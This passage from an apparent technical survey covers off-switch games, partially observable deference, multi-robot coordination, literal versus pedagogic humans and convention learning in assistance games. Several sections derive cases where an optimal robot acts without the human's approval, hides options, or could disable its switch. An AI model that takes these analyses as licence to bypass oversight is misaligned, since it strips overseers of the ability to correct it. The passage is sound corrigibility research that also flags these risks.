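Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her answers depend strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were unrelated to U, as a power cut would be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

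Designers can make the robot wait more readily by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The human in this game knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that the robot can then always wait for her decision, even if she doesn't know the whole state. If the robot's observation would tell her nothing new about the state, her own observation determines whether the action is worth taking on average, so she can decide as well as any pair of policies could. By the same argument, a robot that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait.

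### When the robot should act without asking

In the partially observable off-switch game, each player has a private observation of the state. The robot still chooses between acting, waiting and switching itself off. If it waits, the human still decides whether to let it act or switch it off. Both want the same outcome, and the human is perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues illustrate the game with a woman who wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot has code that is either legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0), and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and the table shows what running it is worth.

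| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, she learns nothing about the code. With version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The pair averages 1.

The only optimal pair does better. The robot runs legacy code at once and waits only if the code is modern. She still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. When the robot waits, she can now infer that the code is modern. The drawback is that the robot sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known the code was legacy.

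Both players reason perfectly here, and they would agree in advance on a plan in which the robot bypasses the human. In the ordinary off-switch game, bypassing her could instead be a sign that the robot was overconfident or that she was unreliable. Finding such plans is hard in general. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether some pair of policies can reach a given reward is NP-complete, even though the game has only one round.

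### More information, less deference

Better information never lowers the reward of an optimal pair, provided both players know what kind of information each receives. However, Garber and colleagues show that a better-informed human does not always get to decide more often.

In a second version of the file game, her system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

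| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit, the robot should always wait for her decision. She agrees if the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best plan is for the robot to run type A at once and wait with type B, which she refuses only if the version is 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but she now decides half as often. Her extra knowledge lets the pair avoid the −5 and run the code in every other case, but only if the robot bypasses her when the code is type A.

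Giving the robot less information can also make it wait less often. In another example, a robot can offer to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits when there are few or some. If it can't tell some from many, it waits only when there are few.

Communication has equally irregular effects. The robot can always wait if it can tell the human everything it has observed, and it never needs to wait if she can tell it everything. When communication is too limited for either, the robot may wait more often or less often than it would with no communication. In one game, letting the human send one bit raises the share of cases in which the robot waits from 20 to 40 per cent.

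Garber and colleagues also claim that giving the robot a few more messages can make it wait less. In their example, the robot has three possible observations, and without a channel it always waits. With one bit, their plan is for the robot to tell the human which of the two rare observations it has made, and to act alone when it makes the common one. This plan earns 9.75 on average, but so does a plan that always waits and uses the bit to separate one rare observation from the other two observations, so the example as printed is a tie. Raising one of its twelve payoffs by half makes the plan that sometimes acts alone strictly better, so the claim is correct (a derivation).

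Garber and colleagues also consider a human who judges the action by her own observation and ignores the robot's choice to wait. A better-informed human can still get to decide less often, but extra information can now also lower the reward, from 1/2 to 1/3 in one example. In such cases, a robot that could choose what she sees would prefer to show her less, so the incentive to interfere returns.

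All of this assumes that asking takes no time or effort. In the earlier example, the robot gains 2 by waiting, so it should act at once if the time and effort the human would spend answering are worth more than 2. The game also has only one round. Over several rounds, a robot might disable its switch, then learn more about what the human wants from another source before deciding whether to act.

Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that bypasses its off switch only when this serves the human is still a concern, because the payoff in the game may leave out some of what she cares about. If it does, a policy that maximizes the payoff may not be the one she would choose. In response, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes having the robot maximize a small set of utilities instead. In an adapted version of the game, these guarantee that the robot remains open to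 correction.

### Several robots, each with its own view

Emmons and colleagues leave games with several assistants to future work. Garber and colleagues' off-switch game also has only one robot, although they note that a team of any size can play optimally without acting at random. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) places the off-switch game in a wider multi-agent framework, but its version also has one robot and one human. The results below are derivations.

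If the human knows everything the robots know between them, every robot can wait for her decision, because her information alone determines which actions are worth taking, as it did with one robot. This condition must hold for the robots' combined information, not just for each robot's separately.

Suppose two robots look after a boiler with two valves, and each sees one valve. Each valve is equally likely to be open or closed. Starting the boiler is worth 10 if the valves are in the same position and −10 if they aren't. The woman in charge can't see either valve. Each robot can ask for her approval or go ahead without it. If at least one asks, she sees which robots asked and can stop the boiler. If neither asks, it starts.

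A robot can't tell from one valve whether the boiler is safe, so if it were the only robot, it could always ask without losing anything. But if both robots always ask, she has to guess, and the average is 0. The average rises to 5, the highest possible, if each robot asks only when its valve is open. She then approves if both ask and stops the boiler if only one does. If neither asks, both valves are closed and the boiler correctly starts. Every plan that reaches this average without further communication starts the boiler without her approval a quarter of the time, because she can learn both positions only if each robot sometimes stays silent.

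A channel would change who decides:

- If the robots share what they see only with each other, they both know whether the boiler is safe. They can start it without her when the valves match and ask only when they don't, so she stops it whenever they ask.
- If they tell her what they see, she knows everything they know, and they can always ask.

Both arrangements earn 5, so the shared reward gives the designers no reason to prefer the one that leaves her in control.

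The concept of interference is harder to extend to several robots. Emmons and colleagues compare signals sent only to the human. With several robots, one robot's action may also change what the others see, and it is less clear what "more informative" should mean when several players receive signals. Garber and colleagues give a two-player example in which an action is worth 2 if two hidden numbers differ and −1 if they match. Each number is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the human sees one number and the robot sees the other, their best average payoff is 3/4. If the human instead learns only whether the numbers differ, and the robot learns nothing, their best average payoff is 1. The second arrangement reveals less in total but gives one player the fact that determines the action's value. No published theorem appears to establish when a team of robots can avoid interfering with what the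 human and the other robots see.

Several robots that hide options from the same person can also hide too many between them. In the CUDA example, one robot could remove the incompatible versions while another removed those with security flaws, and anything left on the list would be both compatible and secure. But if two robots each hide three of the five products, using unrelated information, there is a 30 per cent chance that together they hide all five.

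## Reaching matching policies without a joint plan

An optimal joint policy helps only if each player follows their part of it. Nobody can program the human, and different companies may build the robots, so the players may have to reach matching policies without agreeing on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to future work, but they point out that computing an optimal pair of policies is not the same as solving the game in practice. There may be several optimal pairs, and the players may choose policies from different pairs.

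### Two codes that are equally good

Suppose a woman wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and only she knows which. She can press a red or a blue button, and a robot then pours a drink. The right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. She could press red for tea and blue for coffee, or the other way round.

| | Robot takes red to mean tea | Robot takes red to mean coffee |
|---|---|---|
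| She presses red for tea | 10 | 0 |
| She presses red for coffee | 0 | 10 |

Either code would work as a convention, meaning a shared understanding of what an action signals. But if each player picks a code at random, their codes match only half the time and they average 5, which the robot could earn by ignoring the buttons. If they stick to opposite codes, she always gets the wrong drink.

Watching her for longer doesn't tell the robot which code she uses. A woman who wants tea and presses red for tea will press red every day, and so will a woman who wants coffee and presses red for coffee. A robot that never sees the reward can't tell them apart (a derivation). But the woman can see what the robot pours, so she can correct the mismatch by switching buttons after the first wrong drink, provided the robot doesn't also change how it reads them.

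In many CIRL games, the human's actions also earn reward, which can make one code slightly better than another. Suppose that in the office-supplies game, people who prefer paperclips make two staples, people who prefer staples make two paperclips, and the robot expects this. The pair averages 68, compared with 69 for a literal human and her robot using the ordinary code. If only the human switches back to the ordinary code, the average falls to 24 (again a derivation). Sharing a code therefore matters far more in this game than having the better one.

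The CIRL paper cites Boutilier (1999), *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, for the general problem. If players might fail to coordinate, the value of a situation is hard to define, and so is the best policy for reaching it. Boutilier extends value iteration by adding the state of the players' coordination mechanism to the state of the world. The players can then decide whether to face a coordination problem or avoid it.

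For example, two robots can carry a table through either of two identical doors, earning 10 per trip if they choose the same door and 0 if they don't. Or they can carry a chair each, earning 6 per trip between them. When they carry the table, they choose doors at random until they match, then keep using that door. With one trip left, they should carry chairs, because trying the table earns 5 on average. With two trips left, they should try the table first. Half the time they match and earn 20 over the two trips. Otherwise they earn 0, then switch to chairs and earn 6. This averages 13, compared with 12 for carrying chairs twice (a derivation).

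### Several robots with different codes

The woman with the two buttons can adapt to one robot's code, but she can't always adapt to several at once. Suppose robots from different companies all see the same button press, and each pours her one drink during the day. Each robot is equally likely to use either code. She knows all their codes and presses the button that most of them will read correctly. The results below are derived from these assumptions.

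| Robots | Chance that all use the same code | Average reward per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 6.2 |

These robots all have the same evidence but draw different conclusions from it. Pooled robots avoid the problem because they also share one plan. More signals make a match less likely. Four drinks and four buttons allow 24 one-to-one codes, so three robots that each choose a code at random have a 1 in 576 chance of all matching.

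She could signal to each robot separately, but she would have to remember every robot's code. Separate signals also wouldn't help when the robots learn from each other. Suppose one robot sees her press a button, a second sees only what the first one pours, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of using the right code. The second robot then infers her wish correctly 82 per cent of the time, including the 1 per cent of cases in which both robots reverse the code and the errors cancel out.

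### Literal and pedagogic mismatches

A robot can also misread someone because it is wrong about whether she is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is safer. They start from the literal human, H₀, and define three more players, each in terms of the one before:

- The literal robot, R₀, is a best response to H₀.
- The pedagogic human, H₁, does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
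- The pedagogic robot, R₁, is a best response to H₁.

If U(H, R) is the expected reward of a human and robot together, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. This is true of any game with a shared reward, even if the pedagogic human makes mistakes, as long as she does no worse than the literal one.

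In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

To put numbers on this, suppose both possibilities are equally likely at first. The robot can then take a shortcut across the grass, which is worth 3 if walking there is allowed and −1 if it isn't, or stay on the pavement for 0. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed. The shortcut is worth 3 × 1/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 on average, so the robot takes it. The pedagogic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden and stays on the pavement. The derived averages are:

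| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

The ranking implies that the literal robot's worst case is always at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. That doesn't mean designers should always choose the literal robot, because the two mismatched pairs contain different humans. With a pedagogic human, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one. In this example, the pedagogic robot has the higher average if more than a third of people are pedagogic (a derivation).

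### What people actually do

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned whatever a later learner scored after seeing their demonstration. The robots guessed the reward function from the demonstrations.

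As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching, where the theory predicts it would do better.

One possible reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

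A more accurate model of the teachers didn't help. The researchers gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's actions much better, but its guesses about the reward were no more accurate. They also prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring objectives. In their example of nine observations, one model gives the actions four times the probability that the other does, but gives the true objectives a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent that is one too high for the second figure, but its conclusion is right.)

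That example depends on the robot having a wrong prior, which treats two objectives as equally likely although one occurs twice as often as the other. With the right prior, the better predictor also infers the objective better, by 0.148 to 0.128 (a derivation). The warning still applies to models that are wrong in other ways. For example, a model could predict a person's walking speed perfectly but miss the one gesture that shows where she wants to go.

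The small pilot by Malik and colleagues was more favourable to the pedagogic robot, which clearly outperformed the literal robot in games with five recipes but had only a marginal advantage across all games (p = 0.08). The participants' comments may be more informative, since many said they had behaved in much the same way with both robots, although they knew that only one expected teaching. One had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot. If this is common, a literal robot will often be paired with a pedagogic human, which is the less harmful of the two mismatches. But the pilot's participants worked with a robot in real time, whereas the people in Milli and Dragan's data were teaching another person. Neither study shows how often people teach a robot when nobody has mentioned teaching.

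### Estimating the robot's belief

If the human and robot have agreed on a plan, a pedagogic human can calculate exactly what the robot believes. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic and instead have the human estimate the robot's belief from its actions.

Their method uses a particle filter, which represents her estimate of the robot's belief as 100 candidates. In each round, the robot acts first. The filter updates every candidate for the previous actions, then gives more weight to candidates that make the robot's latest action more probable. If the robot reaches for the coffee, candidates in which it believes she wants coffee gain weight. She then chooses an action that suits this estimate.

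In simulated cooking and grid games, the method brought the robot's belief closer to the human's true preferences than three other methods did. The results also show that knowing the robot's belief isn't enough. A human can know that the robot wrongly thinks she wants coffee and still do nothing to correct it. In the experiments, a nearly error-free human (β = 10) estimated the robot's belief accurately after about 80 steps, compared with about 140 for a human who made more mistakes (β = 5). But the robot ended up with a better idea of what the second human wanted.

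The filter has to know how the robot turns beliefs into actions, so it doesn't solve the problem of unknown codes. The simulations included no real people, and Li, Shi and colleagues leave games with more agents or hidden states to future work. By extrapolation, a human working with ten separate robots would need ten such estimates, or 1,000 candidate beliefs in total.

### Settling the goal in one round

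Players who can't agree on a code may still arrive at the same one if they start reasoning from the same point. Lazarski and Fisac start from a literal human. A literal robot responds to her, a pedagogic human responds to that robot, and a pedagogic robot (which they call pragmatic) responds to the pedagogic human.

In the earlier block-building game, shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2. If the human places a block at the side, the literal robot still considers B more likely and usually puts the next block on top. If she places a block on top, the robot becomes certain she wants B and nearly always puts the next one at the side.

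The literal robot in this model is Boltzmann-rational, so it occasionally chooses the worse action. With β = 1, the human can expect these rewards (derived from the paper's formulas):

| Her block | She wants A | She wants B |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She should therefore place the block at the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B. A robot that expects this can infer her goal from where she places a single block.

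The argument depends on the robot's occasional errors. A literal robot that never erred would always finish B, so both of the woman's moves would earn 0 if she wanted A and 2 if she wanted B. She would then have no reason to prefer either move. If the robot errs very rarely (β = 10), a woman who wants B gains only about 0.0025 by placing her block on top. A perfectly rational human would still follow the code, but a real person might not notice so small a difference.

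Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning leads to an optimal pair of policies when a game meets two conditions:

- **Separate signals:** no action that is best for the pedagogic human under one goal is also best under another.
- **Free signals:** after any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Games that meet both conditions are called action-separable. The first condition implies that the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. The office-supplies game fails both conditions, because θ has infinitely many values and making one of each item usually means the human gives up some reward. Checking the conditions is fast, since the time grows only with the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

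The researchers tested the method without real people, by calculating both robots' beliefs for many priors and levels of human error. If both robots start with a 1 per cent belief in A, a block at the side can never raise the literal robot's belief above 2 per cent, but the pedagogic robot's belief approaches certainty as the human makes fewer mistakes.

Lazarski and Fisac also respond to the worry that pedagogic robots are fragile, arguing that the human's actions influence a pedagogic robot more than a literal one even if its model of her is wrong. The block game supports both sides of this dispute. With a prior of 0.2 for A, the literal robot always builds B, so it is right 80 per cent of the time with any human. The pedagogic robot is always right with a pedagogic human but only 60 per cent of the time with a literal one, because half of the literal people who want B put their block at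 the side. The pedagogic robot therefore does better on average only if more than half of people teach. But someone who wants A can never get it from the literal robot, whereas someone who gets the wrong shape from the pedagogic robot can do better next time by using the other move (a derivation).

The theorem assumes one robot and a fully informed human. The table gives derived results for other cases.

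| Setting | Can one human action still settle the goal? |
|---|---|
| Pooled robots | Yes, if the two conditions hold for the robots' joint actions |
| A robot that doesn't see her action | Not for that robot, so the team may earn less than it would if every robot knew the goal |
| One literal robot and one pedagogic robot | Not for both. After a block at the side, one may try to build B and the other A |
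| A human with a fixed signal y about θ | It can reveal y, but nothing about θ beyond that |
| A human who is still learning θ | No, because she will need to signal again when she knows more |
| A robot with private information | Yes, if only the robot has to act on that information. If she has to act on it too, she also needs a signal from the robot |

### Partners that have never met

Robots from different companies may have to work together the first time they meet, a problem known as zero-shot coordination. Self-play, which trains agents with copies of themselves, doesn't prepare them for this because each group of copies can settle on its own arbitrary conventions.

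In 2020, Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues proposed a method called Other-Play and illustrated it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained by self-play learns to use one of the nine, but players from different pairs match only one time in nine. Players trained with Other-Play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can identify without agreeing on names for the others.

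The method does this by scrambling interchangeable labels during training. It looks for the policy π with the highest average of

J(π, φ(π)),

where J is the expected reward and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. An arbitrary choice such as "the third lever" loses its value because the partner's third lever may be a different one. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints about cards, Other-Play agents did much better than self-play agents with partners from separate training runs.

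In the two-button CIRL game, Other-Play would relabel the buttons, making them worth 5 on average, no more than a guess. Suppose the woman can instead put out a tea cup or a coffee cup. The effort lowers the reward by 1, but the right cup keeps her drink warm, which adds 0.5. The pair earns 9.5 if she puts out the cup that matches the drink she wants and 9 if they use the reverse code, so Other-Play chooses the matching cup (a derivation).

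If the right cup added nothing, both cup codes would earn 9 and separately trained players could again choose different ones. In 2021, Johannes Treutlein, Michael Dennis and colleagues proved that Other-Play is not always optimal for players who share a training method but no labels, because it doesn't break such ties consistently. Adding a tie-breaking rule makes it optimal, but they point out that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary rules of this kind.

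Off-belief learning, another method from 2021, is closer to the reasoning in the block game. An agent learns to act as if all earlier actions had come from a fixed policy, usually a random one, so at first it reads no hidden meaning into them. The policy it learns can then replace the fixed policy in another level of training. Each level leads to a single policy, so separately trained agents can reach the same one if they start with the same fixed policy and train for the same number of levels.

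These methods don't require the agents to agree on a code in advance, but the agents must use the same procedure to find one. Robot makers could adopt a standard procedure, but the human won't have run the algorithm. If the robot's reasoning stops one level above or below hers, the mismatches that Milli and Dragan describe can recur.

### Learning a code through repeated play

Players who meet many times can also learn matching policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this by repeating their single-exchange game, with rewards between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward after each round, but only the human can tell what another response would have earned, because she knows θ.

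They measure success by assistance regret, the difference between a fraction α of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned and what the pair actually earned over T rounds:

α · max Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ

The maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies π_H and π_A, and rₜ is the reward the two players received in round t. Suppose the best fixed policies would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 480. With α = 1, the regret is 320. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the target is about 506 and the regret is about 26.

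The human and the assistant use separate algorithms. After each round, the human gives the past values of θ to a planner that computes a joint policy, and she follows her half. The assistant never sees the joint policy and instead runs a separate learner for each human action, so in the drinks example it would have one for red and one for blue. Each learner tracks which response has recently earned the most reward. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives.

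This works because the human leads and the assistant follows. If both changed codes after every wrong drink, they could swap codes at the same moment and never match (a derivation). The researchers prove that the pair's regret is at most the sum of three terms:

- the planner's own regret
- the assistant's tracking regret, which compares it with a policy that changes as often as the plan does
- a small term for the chance that the plan changes more often than expected

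The human should therefore change her plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly. The planner uses an optimization method whose solutions change slowly. It also uses the same random numbers each time it turns a solution into a definite policy, so the policy changes only if the solution does.

The plan changes roughly √T times, and tracking regret grows roughly as √(T × number of changes), so the regret is about T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. Halving this average takes 16 times as many rounds.

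The players can reduce the regret to about √T, or 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, if they begin with a shared dictionary that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. The human can then communicate a new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it. With two buttons and two drinks, the assistant has four possible policies, so two presses can specify one. But the dictionary is itself a convention that the players must agree on beforehand, and it is not known whether they can reach this rate without one.

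The factor 1 − 1/e comes from the limit on efficient planning described earlier, not from the lack of an agreed code. But the drinks example has only 16 joint policies, so a planner can compare them all, and the pair could approach the full reward of the best one (a derivation). The human's half of the method is less realistic than the robot's, because few people could run such a planner. The proof still gives a practical reason to keep a code stable while a robot is learning it.

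The guarantees cover one assistant. Several robots can be treated as one assistant with more actions, but the bound grows quickly as robots are added. If each robot has three actions, adding another robot multiplies the number of rounds needed to guarantee the same average regret by about 27 (derived from the bound's main term). Fewer rounds may be enough in practice.

Assistants that learn separately may never reach a good joint policy. Suppose a team of two robots earns 1 if both lift a table, 0.3 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both start by standing still, neither can gain by lifting alone. Each robot can therefore have zero individual regret while the team earns 0.7 less per round than it would if both lifted. This result is also derived here.

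The result extends to some partially informed humans. Suppose the human sees only a signal about θ in each round, and knows how likely each θ is given that signal. If each θ is drawn independently given the signal, she can plan with average rewards, and the guarantee holds on average against the best policy based on her signals (a derivation). A human who is still learning what she likes can't do this, because she sees rewards only for the chosen actions, and planning also requires the rewards for the alternatives. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case in which the assistant also has private information.
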